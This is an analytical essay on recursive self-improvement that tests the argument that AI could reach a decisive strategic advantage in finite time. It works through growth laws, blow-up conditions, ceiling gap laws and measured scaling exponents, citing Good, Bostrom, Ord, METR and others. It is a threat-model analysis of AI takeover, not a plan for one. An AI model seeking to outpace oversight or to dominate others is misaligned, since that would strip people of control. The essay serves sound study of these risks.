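# Can Recursive Self-Improvement Reach Decisive Capability in Finite Time? The Growth Laws the Argument Needs

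## Recursive self-improvement and the argument to be tested

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a feedback loop in which artificial intelligence (AI) contributes to research that produces better AI, which then contributes more. Some writers conclude that this loop will bring an AI system to a very high level of capability using a finite amount of resources, and therefore in finite time. Whether they are right depends on how fast improvement proceeds at each level of capability, how quickly people or machines spend the resources, and what a system can do once it reaches a high level.

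### From Good's ultraintelligent machine to present usage

The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its best-known early statement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, which would leave human intelligence far behind. He called this machine "the last invention that man need ever make", in a passage reprinted in the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build it within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*).

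Good described one step, in which a machine designs a better machine. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that Good left the repetition implicit, and spells it out as a first AI that creates a second, which creates a third, and so on. Good's passage doesn't specify how large each step is or how long it takes, and both matter. Suppose the first redesign adds half a point of capability, the next a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on. Every machine is better than its predecessor, as Good required, but the total gain never exceeds one point.

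Later writers asked what makes self-improvement recursive. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky reserved the term "recursive self-improvement" for changes that expand a system's capacity to improve, rather than its performance on tasks. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *What Improves, Who Drives It*. They define the "improver" as whatever proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes to a system. If a company retrains a coding agent every month by the same procedure, the agent might write better code each time, but the improver stays the same. By their definition, self-improvement becomes recursive when the changes reach the improver too.

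Usage of the term has loosened since. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, traced the vocabulary from Good onward and found that most of the terms were coined once and never reused. "Recursive self-improvement" (RSI) is among the few that caught on, but with several meanings. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that some people use RSI for any feedback from AI into AI development. Others require feedback strong enough for super-exponential growth, meaning growth that eventually overtakes every exponential, and still others require full autonomy. METR decided to stop using the term in any technical sense.

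Whether RSI is already happening depends on whether the term is used strictly or broadly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* takes RSI to be an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and states that "we are not there yet". The same essay reports that the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase as of May 2026, while people still chose which problems to work on. Ord's definition covers that situation, because it ranges from cases where humans do almost all of the work to cases where AI does all of it. It also includes loops whose gains soon die out. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, also apply the term to any use of AI to accelerate AI research. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, treats RSI as a property of a whole research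 system, which may include human researchers, laboratories and computing infrastructure as well as the models.

Most published work falls into this mixed category. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, classified 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found that nearly all study systems in which an automatic signal, such as a test suite or a proof checker, guides the improvement while a human audits the outcome. Few study loops that both validate their own changes without human review and rewrite the standard for judging those changes.

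The broad sense of RSI suits a question about how far and how fast the loop can run, because it includes loops with human reviewers, and the time they take helps set the pace. But the existence of RSI in this sense does not establish whether an explosion will occur, since the loop may be too weak to produce one.

### What a growth model needs

To predict the progress of someone learning Spanish by reading newspapers, we need a measure of her skill, the rate at which it improves, and a way to measure time.

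The share of words a Spanish learner understands on a page cannot exceed 100%, but the number of words she knows has no fixed maximum. Models of AI also differ in whether the quantity they measure has a maximum. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, combines ten scores for things like planning, memory and tool use into a single index between 0 and 1. Ord describes economic models that instead track computing efficiency, which determines how much AI labour a given stock of computing power yields and has no upper limit in the models. Burtsev measures, on a logarithmic scale, how far the cost of completing a fixed panel of tasks has fallen. The choice of measure limits what a model can conclude, because a score with a maximum of 1 can move closer to 1 but cannot go to infinity, however fast the system behind it improves.

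Her rate of improvement changes as she goes. Each word she knows helps her guess others from context, which speeds her up, but the words she has yet to learn are rarer, which slows her down. A growth law gives the rate of improvement at each level, taking both effects into account. In AI research, the first effect corresponds to better systems doing more of the work, and the second to ideas getting harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones.

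Progress can be measured against hours of reading or calendar weeks. If a reader needs 400 hours and reads ten hours a week, she needs 40 weeks. But if she reads ten hours in the first week and half as much in each week that follows, her total never passes 20 hours, so she never finishes, even though the amount of reading is finite. Models of self-improvement that measure progress against resources used need a similar conversion to calendar time. Chojecki combines fees for software services, processor time and minutes of operators' work into a single unit. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) treats compute, data, energy and capital separately and lets each change over time.

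### Three meanings of "in finite time"

In some models, capability passes every finite level before a definite date. Ord calls this singular growth because the curve has a singularity, a vertical asymptote, at that date. He takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI does all the research needed to double computing speeds and the first doubling takes two years. The AI then runs twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would be complete after four years. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. People who use these models typically expect them to stop fitting reality before that date, but value them for describing a long stretch of the growth leading up to it.

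A second meaning is only that capability reaches some fixed level by some date, and Burtsev uses this one. He defines the first-crossing time for any level as the earliest moment when capability is at least that high, and he chooses two levels on his scale to represent general intelligence and superintelligence. This requirement is weak. Capability that doubles every year grows a thousandfold in ten years, and capability that grows by 1% a year does so in about 694 years, so both meet it. The requirement rules out only cases where capability never reaches the chosen level, for instance because progress plateaus below it. Determining whether the wait is ten years or seven centuries requires the constants in the growth law, which a proof of finiteness alone does not provide.

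The third meaning, reaching a fixed level before others can respond, is the one that worries people. Here the time taken matters only relative to something else, such as how long a rival needs to catch up or a government needs to act. Ord considers a constant tenfold speed-up, which produces a decade of human-only progress each year. At that pace, a six-month lead is worth five years of ordinary progress. Yet the speed-up does not change the shape of the growth curve, which is singular or even super-exponential only if it was before. Ord also expects RSI to speed up AI development relative to safety research and to society's ability to understand and respond.

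Singular growth in an unbounded measure guarantees that the system crosses every fixed level, but not that it stays ahead of its rivals. Burtsev models several research groups that learn from one another and finds that improvements passing between them can make the whole field self-amplifying, even when no group would be self-amplifying on its own. If recursive improvement works this way, rivals may accelerate together, and others may cross a threshold soon after the first.

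### The argument in four premises

The finite-time argument, in the form that matters for power, needs all of the following.

1. Improvement obeys a certain growth law, at every level between the present one and the target.
2. Under that law, a finite amount of resources is enough to reach a very high level of capability.
3. Someone, or the system itself, spends resources at no less than some minimum rate, so the finite amount takes only a finite time.
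4. The level is decisive: it gives one actor or system enough capability to prevail over all others combined.

The first premise is an ambitious empirical claim, because it covers capability levels that no system has yet reached. The second can be settled by mathematics once the growth law is given, but it is true for some laws and false for others, even among laws under which the system improves forever. The third, like the reader's weekly hours, limits how long the climb can take. If the climb takes 1,000 units of resources and spending never drops below five units a day, it lasts at most 200 days. Without a minimum rate of spending, no limit is guaranteed.

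Together these three premises establish only that a system reaches a fixed level by some date. The fourth premise concerns a system's standing relative to others rather than its score, so it requires the third meaning of "in finite time". A level that everybody reaches in the same month gives nobody an advantage. The argument does not require capability to become infinite, so a critic who shows that singular growth is impossible rules out only one route to the conclusion.

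### Who argues this way, and who doubts it

Chojecki comes closest to stating the first three premises in full, in a theorem whose conditions imply that an early general agent becomes superintelligent in finite time with finite resources. "Superintelligent" here roughly means that the agent beats teams of human experts across a battery of tests and meets further conditions on its rate of improvement. Getting from such results to power over others requires a separate argument.

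The philosopher Nick Bostrom is the usual source of this argument. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of it, restates his model as an equation in which the growth rate of a system's intelligence equals the effort put into improving it divided by its resistance to improvement, or "recalcitrance". An intelligent system is likely to put some of its own intelligence into that effort. If recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. According to the paper, Bostrom considers this enough for a decisive strategic advantage, a lead that lets one actor dominate the rest. In this restatement, his argument requires fast growth and a head start, but does not require intelligence to become infinite.

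The same critique also questions the assumption that recalcitrance is constant. Recalcitrance may rise as the system becomes more intelligent, and if it rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is linear and there is no explosion. The critique rightly describes this objection as not decisive, since it replaces one assumed growth law with another. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises older objections from Toby Walsh, who argued in 2016 that an intelligence explosion is far from inevitable because returns may diminish, intelligence may have physical limits, and passing the human level may not set off rapid self-improvement in machines, as that level may not be special.

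Ord is the main skeptic of singular growth among those who take RSI seriously. He argues that capability can become infinite in finite time only if the duration of each feedback cycle shrinks towards zero fast enough, which he considers highly unlikely. He warns, though, that growth well short of singular could still be dangerously fast. Burtsev questions how long the feedback would last, since a research system may amplify its own gains for a while and then stop doing so because further progress has become too hard.

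METR is less certain. Its researchers list several things that could stall an acceleration, including shortages of data, computing power and experiments. They do not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

Anthropic's essay also raises a different kind of doubt, which concerns the fourth premise. The company argues that even an AI that builds its own successors cannot learn the effects of taking a drug for decades without waiting decades, or hold an election sooner than a constitution allows. Much of the world would not speed up, which is a reason to expect a delay between a high score and its effects. But the system might still be far ahead of every rival, since they would face the same delays.

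## Growth laws that reach a threshold and growth laws that reach infinity

A growth law already determines how long a climb takes. Let A stand for capability and f(A) for the rate of improvement at level A, so that dA/dt = f(A). Just as a driver at 50 kilometres an hour needs a fiftieth of an hour for each kilometre, a system at level A needs 1/f(A) units of time for each unit of capability. Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ to a target A₁ gives

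time = ∫ dA / f(A), with A running from A₀ to A₁.

If f instead gives the capability gained per unit of resources, the same integral gives the resources needed, which is the subject of the second premise.

### A fixed target

Suppose that f is continuous and positive at every level from A₀ to A₁ inclusive. Then it has a minimum m > 0 on that range, and reaching A₁ takes at most (A₁ − A₀)/m. For example, a system that has 100 points to gain and always gains at least two points a year gains them all within 50 years. This bound holds whether improvement speeds up or slows down.

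This guarantee is easy to obtain but may be of little use, because a finite time can be extremely long. Under the law dA/dt = e^(−A), each extra point of capability makes further progress about 2.7 times slower. If time is measured in years, capability takes about 2.7 × 10⁴³ years to rise from 1 to 100.

If the rate of improvement falls to zero as capability approaches the target A₁, the rate has no positive minimum, and whether the system reaches A₁ in finite time depends on how quickly the rate falls.

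### The condition for infinity

Capability becomes infinite in finite time if the integral from A₀ to infinity is finite, and the integral's value is the time until the vertical asymptote. If the integral is infinite, capability may grow forever but is finite at every date. Ord calls a finite integral the blow-up condition, and also requires f to be positive at every capability level so that growth never stops.

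Whether the total time is finite depends only on the growth law at very high levels. A slow stretch between levels 100 and 1,000 delays the asymptote but removes it only if progress stops there. Rapid acceleration over that stretch doesn't create an asymptote if the growth law weakens enough at higher levels.

The usual family of laws is dA/dt = kA^p, where k sets the overall speed and p is the growth exponent. For p = 1 growth is exponential, and the time to reach A₁ is ln(A₁/A₀)/k. For any other exponent, the integral gives

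time = (A₁^(1−p) − A₀^(1−p)) / (k(1−p)).

When p is below 1, the term A₁^(1−p) grows without limit as the target rises, and so does the time. When p is above 1, that term shrinks towards zero and the time never exceeds A₀^(1−p) / (k(p−1)), so A reaches every finite level before then.

All three systems in the table have A₀ = 1 and k = 0.5 per year, so they start out improving at the same rate. Times are in years.

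| Gain in capability | p = 0.8 | p = 1 | p = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 5.8 | 4.6 | 3.7 |
| Hundredfold | 15.1 | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Millionfold | 148.5 | 27.6 | 9.4 |
| Trillionfold | 2,502 | 55.3 | 9.96 |
| Infinite | never | never | 10 |

The doubling times explain the pattern. With p = 1, every doubling takes 1.39 years. With p = 0.8, the first takes 1.49 years and each later one takes about 15% longer than the last. With p = 1.2, the first takes 1.29 years and each later one takes about 13% less time than the last, so infinitely many doublings take ten years in total. The fastest and slowest systems reach a tenfold gain about two years apart, but they reach a millionfold gain more than a century apart.

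In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Moravec (2003) wrote exponents above 1 as (n+1)/n, set k and the starting level to 1, and obtained a singularity at exactly time n. An exponent of 1.2 gives n = 5, so the singularity comes after five years, and halving k to 0.5 doubles the wait to ten. Moravec was surprised that an exponent of 2 was enough, but any exponent above 1 produces a singularity, which comes later as the exponent approaches 1. Whether AI research has such an exponent is an empirical question about its returns.

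### When progress follows no exact law

Real progress is unlikely to follow an exact power law, so a result that needs only a minimum rate of improvement is more useful. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari prove one in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*. They write I for capability, and suppose that above some level it always improves at a rate of at least aI^p, with a positive and p greater than 1. A system that starts above this level, at I(0), must then reach infinity within a time of

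I(0)^(1−p) / (a(p−1)).

The proof compares the system with an imaginary one that follows the power law exactly. The real system never falls behind it, so it reaches infinity at least as early. With a = 0.5, p = 1.2 and I(0) = 1, the upper bound on the time to reach infinity is ten years, the same as the asymptote in the table.

The printed theorem also gives a bound for a system that starts below the level where the condition begins to apply, but this bound is negative. If the condition applies from level 100 upwards and the other numbers stay the same, the bound puts the explosion about six years before the start. Correcting the formula wouldn't help, because the condition doesn't restrict growth below level 100, so the system might stall there.

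Jafari and colleagues also prove that capability cannot become infinite at a finite date if two conditions hold. The first is that capability improves no faster than a(t)φ(I), where the multiplier a(t) may change over time but stays bounded over every finite period. The second is that the integral of 1/φ out to infinity is infinite, which is true of power laws with p at or below 1.

The condition on the multiplier is easy to overlook. If dI/dt = I/(10 − t) and I starts at 1, improvement is proportional to capability at any moment, as in exponential growth. But the solution, 10/(10 − t), goes to infinity in year 10 because the multiplier, 1/(10 − t), does. One of the paper's case studies makes this mistake. It assumes that capital and the accumulated multiplier on improvement both become infinite at a finite date, but concludes that capability stays finite if p ≤ 1. Under those assumptions,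 capability becomes infinite too. Elsewhere the paper argues that borrowing limits and financing costs keep capital growth exponential at most, in which case p ≤ 1 does rule out infinite capability at a finite date.

### What physical limits can exclude

No computer has infinite power or bandwidth, and Jafari and colleagues turn this fact into a theorem. By Landauer's principle, erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, which depends on temperature. A facility's power supply and cooling therefore limit how many bits it can erase per second, and its memory and data links limit how many it can move. The lowest of these limits sets the facility's maximum processing rate at each moment.

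The model multiplies this rate by a factor Φ(I), which reflects how much a system at level I improves with each unit of processing. If processing stays within physical limits and the integral of 1/Φ out to infinity is infinite, capability cannot become infinite in finite time.

Physics supplies only the limit on processing. Suppose that Φ(I) = I^1.2 and that the power supply holds the multiplier at 0.5. Capability still reaches infinity in year 10, and halving the power only delays this to year 20. In this model a power cap limits the multiplier k but does not change the exponent p, so ruling out infinity requires a further assumption about the growth law, namely how fast the benefit of each unit of processing rises with capability. Measurements of a facility's power and bandwidth cannot establish that assumption.

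The benchmark measure defined in the same paper cannot reach infinity because it has a maximum. It shows, on a logarithmic scale, how far a system's errors have fallen towards an irreducible minimum. If the reference system's error is ten times the minimum on every task, no later system can score above ln 10, or about 2.3. The blow-up theorem therefore needs a different measure, without a maximum.

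### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Among power laws, exponential growth marks the boundary, and anything faster is singular. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of power laws. His main example is

dA/dt = A ln A.

Here the proportional growth rate is ln A, which rises without limit as A does, so growth is super-exponential. The time to climb from A₀ to A₁ is ln(ln A₁) − ln(ln A₀), which also rises without limit as A₁ does, though extremely slowly. A system that starts at A = 2.718 reaches a million-digit value in under 15 years but never reaches infinity.

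Substituting x = ln A turns the law into dx/dt = x, so the logarithm of capability grows exponentially and capability grows doubly exponentially, as A₀ raised to the power e^t. The starting level A₀ has to be above 1. At exactly 1, the logarithm is zero and capability stays constant.

Ord tabulates many such laws. In the selection below, T is the date of the asymptote, and the middle column gives the rough shape of the growth.

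| Rate of improvement, f(A) | Capability over time | Singular? |
|---|---|---|
| e^(−A) | ln t | No |
| √A | t² | No |
| A | e^t | No |
| A ln A | e^(e^t) | No |
| A (ln A)² | e^(1/(T−t)) | Yes |
| A^1.001 | 1/(T−t)^1000 | Yes |
| A² | 1/(T−t) | Yes |
| e^A | −ln(T−t) | Yes |

Squaring the logarithm in A ln A produces a singularity, and so does raising it to the power 1.001. Multiplying A ln A by ln(ln A) instead gives triple exponential growth, which is still not singular. Under e^A, in the last row, capability stays below that of any singular power law for most of the run-up to T, then rises sharply at the very end.

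The inventor Ray Kurzweil proposed nearly the same law two decades before Ord. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he models W, the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. He notes that W reaches a singularity if dW/dt is proportional to any power of W above 1. He finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy, and he prefers dW/dt = W + W ln W.

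The logarithm represents a network effect. If the internet doubles in size, it becomes more useful to each user, but not twice as useful. Kurzweil assumes that the value to each of n users is proportional to ln n, so the total value is proportional to n ln n. Ord independently made a similar argument. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to ln A because they learn a little from one another, then progress is proportional to A ln A.

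As evidence, Kurzweil cites the doubling time of computing power at a given price, which fell from three years early in the twentieth century to two years around the middle and one year by the time he wrote the book. He had already called this pattern "double" exponential growth in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). But the 2005 appendix also derives doubly exponential growth without a network effect, by combining a plain proportional law with exponentially growing spending on computers. The shortening doubling times are therefore weak evidence for the logarithm, since rising spending would shorten them too.

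A growth law that never becomes infinite can still reach a threshold sooner than one that does. Kurzweil's law, multiplied by 0.5 and started from 1, begins at the same rate as the systems in the first table. It reaches a hundredfold gain in 3.4 years and a millionfold gain in 5.4, while the singular law with p = 1.2 takes 6.0 and 9.4 years. The singular law catches up only when both have grown by a factor of about 10⁶⁴.

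### Are the intermediate laws too special to matter?

Economists call exponential growth a "knife-edge" case of the power law because it requires p to be exactly 1. If p could take any value in a range, the probability that it would equal 1 would be zero. Growth under A ln A looks even less likely, since A ln A grows faster than A but more slowly than A^p for every p above 1.

Ord replies that this conclusion depends mostly on assuming a power law. He argues that someone unsure of the law's form should give some probability to A ln A, particularly as it has a plausible mechanism. He concedes that A ln A belongs to a narrow class of laws, and that progress could easily fall below that class if ideas get harder to find or researchers duplicate one another's work. He gives the class more weight mainly because it becomes far larger once a model includes the time each round of feedback takes.

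Even without that addition, the class includes A multiplied by ln A raised to any power greater than 0 and up to 1, not just A ln A. Ord describes a capability measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on. This growth is faster than exponential but not singular, and it corresponds to A multiplied by the square root of ln A, up to a constant factor. Someone who saw those monthly figures and assumed a power law would wrongly predict an asymptote.

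Growiec (2010), in *Knife-edge conditions in the modeling of long-run growth regularities*, argues that assuming any regular growth path, exponential or otherwise, imposes at least one knife-edge condition on a model. By that standard, a single exponent that holds at every level of capability is also a special assumption, so being a special case isn't enough reason to dismiss a growth law. But some special cases are more fragile than others. A system with p = 1.2 remains singular if the exponent is really 1.19, whereas multiplying A ln A by even a tiny positive power of A makes it singular.

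So the knife-edge objection has some force if the question is whether capability becomes infinite, but much less if the question is when it crosses a fixed level, because moving the exponent p slightly above or below 1 hardly changes the crossing time. With the constants used above, capability becomes infinite in year 200 if p = 1.01, and never does if p = 1 or 0.99. Yet a millionfold gain takes 25.8 years with p = 1.01, 27.6 with p = 1 and 29.6 with p = 0.99.

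### Why modellers use laws that they expect to fail

Most people who work with singular laws do not predict infinity. The economic forecaster Tom Davidson, for instance, draws on models in which growth accelerates over thousands of years. But in Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), he defines "explosive growth" as world output growing by more than 30% a year. At 30%, output doubles about every 2.6 years. An economy could meet that definition for a decade and then slow down.

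*AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, is a partial exception. Its timelines forecast tracks an AI system's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long those tasks take people. *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that an AI much more capable than humans would have an infinite time horizon, because it would outperform them on tasks of every length. The time horizon would be infinite because it is defined by comparison with humans, and the AI's abilities would still be finite.

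Ord compares a singular law to the exponential law of population growth, which describes the early years well even though crowding eventually stops the growth. The complete law contains a damping term that is negligible at first and dominates later. Physicists similarly treat a singularity in a model as a sign that something the model leaves out must take over before that point.

The fit can be remarkably good. Suppose that the true law is

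dA/dt = 0.5A^1.2 × (1 − A/10⁹),

which brings growth to a halt at a billion times the starting level. The simple law with p = 1.2 has an asymptote in year 10, and the true law has none. Yet the true system reaches a millionfold gain less than two hours after the simple law predicts, at the end of a climb of more than nine years. A forecaster who used the simple law would be wrong about infinity and almost exactly right about the first six orders of magnitude.

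The same example shows that there may be little warning of a ceiling. If the ceiling were 10⁵ instead of 10⁹, the system would reach a thousandfold gain after about seven and a half years, only some two days later than under the simple law. But it would never reach the millionfold gain that the simple law predicts less than two years after that.

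## How a gap to a ceiling closes: sublinear, linear and superlinear laws

A capability measure with a ceiling, such as Chojecki's index, cannot become infinite, but a system might still reach the ceiling itself. A growth law for such a measure is easiest to write in terms of the gap u, the distance between the current score and the ceiling:

du/dR = −a·u^β.

Here R is the amount of resources spent so far, a sets the overall speed, and β is the gap exponent. For any positive β, the rate falls to zero as the gap closes, so the earlier bound for a fixed target does not cover the ceiling itself. Adding up the cost of each small step gives the resources needed to shrink the gap from u₀ to u₁:

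resources = (u₀^(1−β) − u₁^(1−β)) / (a(1−β)),

or ln(u₀/u₁)/a if β is exactly 1.

### A tank, a cup and a chemical reaction

When β is below 1, the law is sublinear. The term u₁^(1−β) falls to zero as the gap closes, and the system reaches the ceiling after using u₀^(1−β) / (a(1−β)) in resources. A straight-sided water tank with a hole in its base follows a law of this kind, with β = 1/2 and time in place of resources, because water leaves at a speed proportional to the square root of its depth. If the water is 60 centimetres deep and the level starts to fall at one centimetre a minute, the tank would empty in an hour at that rate. The flow weakens as the level drops, so the tank empties in two hours.

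When β = 1, the law is linear and the gap shrinks exponentially, as u₀e^(−aR). A cup of coffee cools roughly like this. If it starts 60 degrees warmer than the room and loses about one degree in the first minute, it is still about 8 degrees warmer after two hours, and in theory it never reaches room temperature.

When β is above 1, the law is superlinear and the gap eventually shrinks as a power of the resources, R^(−1/(β−1)). A chemical reaction in which molecules have to meet in pairs has β = 2, since each remaining molecule has fewer others to react with as the supply runs down. If 60 grams react at an initial rate of one gram a minute, 20 grams are left after two hours and 2.4 grams after a day.

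A sublinear law closes the last part of a gap faster than a linear or superlinear one. Each halving of the gap takes 2^(β−1) times as long as the one before. The tank loses half its depth in 35 minutes, half of the rest in 25, and half of what then remains in 18, so infinitely many halvings fit into two hours. The coffee takes 42 minutes for every halving, and the reaction takes 60, then 120, then 240. The tank's level falls more and more slowly, but the fraction of the remaining water that drains each minute keeps rising. Progress towards the ceiling can therefore follow a sublinear law without speeding up, as long as it slows only mildly.

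The three cases match the growth laws for unbounded measures. If u is the share of tasks that a system fails, then A = 1/u is the average number of tasks per failure, and the gap law becomes

dA/dR = a·A^(2−β).

This is the power law with growth exponent p = 2 − β. When β is below 1, p is above 1 and tasks per failure go to infinity after a finite amount of resources. When β = 1, the linear gap law, tasks per failure grow exponentially, and when β = 2 they grow at a constant rate.

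### What the exponent costs

In the table, a = 0.1 and the gap starts at 0.5. The entries are units of resources.

| Remaining gap | β = 1/2 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.8 | 16 | 80 |
| 0.01 | 12.1 | 39 | 980 |
| 0.0001 | 13.9 | 85 | 99,980 |
| 0 | 14.1 | never | never |

Growth under any of the three laws reaches every target below the ceiling in finite time, so an argument needs a sublinear law only if its target is the ceiling itself. Chojecki assumes a sublinear law, but for a normalised rate of self-improvement rather than for capability.

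The exponent still strongly affects how many resources are needed. Shrinking the gap from 0.01 to 0.0001 takes about a hundred times the resources used to reach 0.01 when β = 2, but fewer than two units when β = 1/2.

Some of the difference comes from the starting speed, because with the same a the sublinear law begins almost three times as fast as the superlinear one. If a is adjusted so that all three laws begin at 0.05 per unit, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes 17, 39 and 490 units. Shrinking the gap from 0.5 to 0.4, however, takes 2.1, 2.2 and 2.5 units. A forecaster who had seen only that early stretch would struggle to tell the laws apart, and could misjudge the total time to reach 0.01 by a factor of almost thirty.

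### Reaching the ceiling exactly

Control engineers care about whether a machine exactly reaches the state in which it should settle, such as a robot arm's resting position. The gap is the machine's distance from that state. *Lyapunov Functions can Exactly Quantify Rate Performance of Nonlinear Differential Equations* (Jagt and Peet, 2026) compares three kinds of decay, in which a distance y shrinks at a rate of k, ky or ky². These are gap laws with exponents of 0, 1 and 2. With an exponent of 0, the distance shrinks at a constant speed until it reaches zero.

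A system is finite-time stable if it stays near its target after a small disturbance and reaches the target within a finite "settling time". Garg (2026), in *Equivalence of Finite- and Fixed-time Stability to Asymptotic Stability*, restates the usual test that if some measure V of the distance always shrinks at a rate of at least cV^α, with α between 0 and 1, the settling time is at most V₀^(1−α) / (c(1−α)). This is the same formula as for the draining tank. Like the blow-up theorem of Jafari and colleagues, the test requires only a minimum rate. *Finite-time stability of continuous autonomous systems* (2000), a standard reference, gives results of this form and examines how sensitive such systems are to perturbations.

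Garg also proves a more general version. If the gap shrinks at a rate of at least φ(u), and the integral of 1/φ down to a gap of zero is finite, then the system arrives in finite time. Garg adds that the integral near zero is finite whenever the proportional rate, φ(u)/u, goes to infinity as the gap closes. That is not quite enough. Under the law

du/dR = −a·u·ln(1/u),

the proportional rate does go to infinity, but the gap never reaches zero. In terms of tasks per failure, this is the law A ln A, which never becomes infinite. With the table's constants it takes 19 units to reach a gap of 0.01 and 26 to reach 0.0001, so it beats the linear law by a wide margin without ever arriving.

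To arrive in finite time, a system's speed must also be unusually sensitive to the gap near the target. Bhat and Bernstein (1997), in *Finite-Time Stability of Homogeneous Systems*, note that systems with Lipschitz dynamics converge exponentially at best, so their settling time is infinite. "Lipschitz" means that a change in the state alters the speed by at most some fixed multiple of that change. The tank has no such fixed multiple. With a = 1, its speed is 10 times the gap when the gap is 0.01, and 100 times the gap when the gap is 0.0001.

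If the speed of AI research depends smoothly on the remaining headroom and falls to zero with it, β is at least 1 near the ceiling. A proposed sublinear law for research therefore needs a mechanism that produces it. In the tank, gravity produces the square root. In a control system, an engineer can program the controller to push hard relative to a small remaining error.

A more ordinary way to reach a ceiling is to get the top score on a test while the ability it measures can still grow. A child who learns ten new words a week finishes a list of 100 words in ten weeks, at a constant speed (β = 0). A perfect score on the list is little evidence of how many more words the child could learn.

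### An assumed exponent and its effect on dates

Burtsev uses a gap law with calendar time in place of resources. His frontier function,

f(x) = (1 − x/X)^β,

gives the productivity of research at capability x, relative to its present value, when X is the limit of the current research paradigm. He sets present capability to 0 and the limit to 1, and places artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 0.5 and artificial superintelligence (ASI) at 0.8 for illustration. In the baseline, before he adds any feedback from AI to research, capability rises at a rate of r·f(x), with r = 1/24 per year and β = 2. The gap has to fall from 1 to 0.5 for AGI, which takes 24 years, and to 0.2 for ASI, which takes 96.

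Other exponents give very different dates. The second and third columns below keep Burtsev's r and change only β. Burtsev chose r so that AGI would arrive around 2050, in line with surveys of AI experts. The last column therefore adjusts r to keep AGI at 24 years. All times are in years.

| β | AGI | ASI | ASI, with AGI held at 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 14 | 27 | 45 |
| 1 | 17 | 39 | 56 |
| 2 | 24 | 96 | 96 |

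The last column is the fairer comparison because the survey date is the only part of the baseline with outside support. Even so, the wait between AGI and ASI ranges from 21 to 72 years. Burtsev describes β = 2 as a structural assumption, chosen partly because the resulting equation has an exact solution, and says no direct empirical estimates constrain it. He presents the dates as outputs of his assumptions, not as forecasts.

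The timing also depends on the ceiling, X, which Burtsev expects a new architecture or theoretical insight could raise. If X were 1.25 instead of 1, with β = 2 and the original r, AGI would take 20 years and ASI 53. ASI would arrive more than 40 years sooner than with X = 1 because its threshold would no longer lie in the slow final stretch before the ceiling.

### Learning curves as gap laws

Measurements of how gaps close do exist for language models, although they describe a fixed training method that absorbs more computing power, and not a system that improves its own methods. Researchers usually fit a learning curve of the form

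u = c·R^(−α),

where R is now the total computing power used in training. The curve implies a gap law. Differentiating gives du/dR = −αc·R^(−α−1), and solving the curve for R gives R = (u/c)^(−1/α). Substituting the second into the first gives

du/dR = −αc^(−1/α) · u^(1+1/α).

So β = 1 + 1/α, which is above 1 for every positive α. Halving the gap multiplies the total computing power by 2^(1/α).

Most of the measurements are of a model's loss, or how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Text is partly unpredictable, so the loss has a floor above zero, and the gap is the distance to that floor. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys the published exponents. For Chinchilla, a 2022 study of how to divide computing power between model size and data, the exponent of the gap is 0.154. OpenAI did not publish its fit for GPT-4, but the paper estimates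 an exponent of 0.120 from points read off a chart, over about ten orders of magnitude in computing power.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for correct answers, gives much larger exponents. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours and tracked its success rate on 1,000 problems held back from training. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the results. At high computing power, the gap between this curve and its ceiling shrinks as a power law with an exponent between 1.56 and 1.70, depending on which part of the run they used for the fit.

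| What was measured | α | β | Computing power to halve the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate on mathematics problems | 1.56 to 1.70 | about 1.6 | × 1.5 to 1.6 |
| Loss, Chinchilla | 0.154 | 7.5 | × 90 |
| Loss, GPT-4 | 0.120 | 9.3 | × 320 |
| Loss, 2026 experiments, floor of 1.05 | 0.074 | 14.5 | × 12,000 |
| Loss, 2026 experiments, floor near zero | 0.048 | 22 | × 1.9 million |

The last two rows come from the same training runs, which *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* also reports. The runs do not determine the floor, and changing the assumed floor moves β from 14.5 to 22. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found a similar problem in six Pythia models. Leaving out the floor changed the exponent for model size by nearly a factor of two, and fitting the gap directly would need an extremely accurate estimate of the floor.

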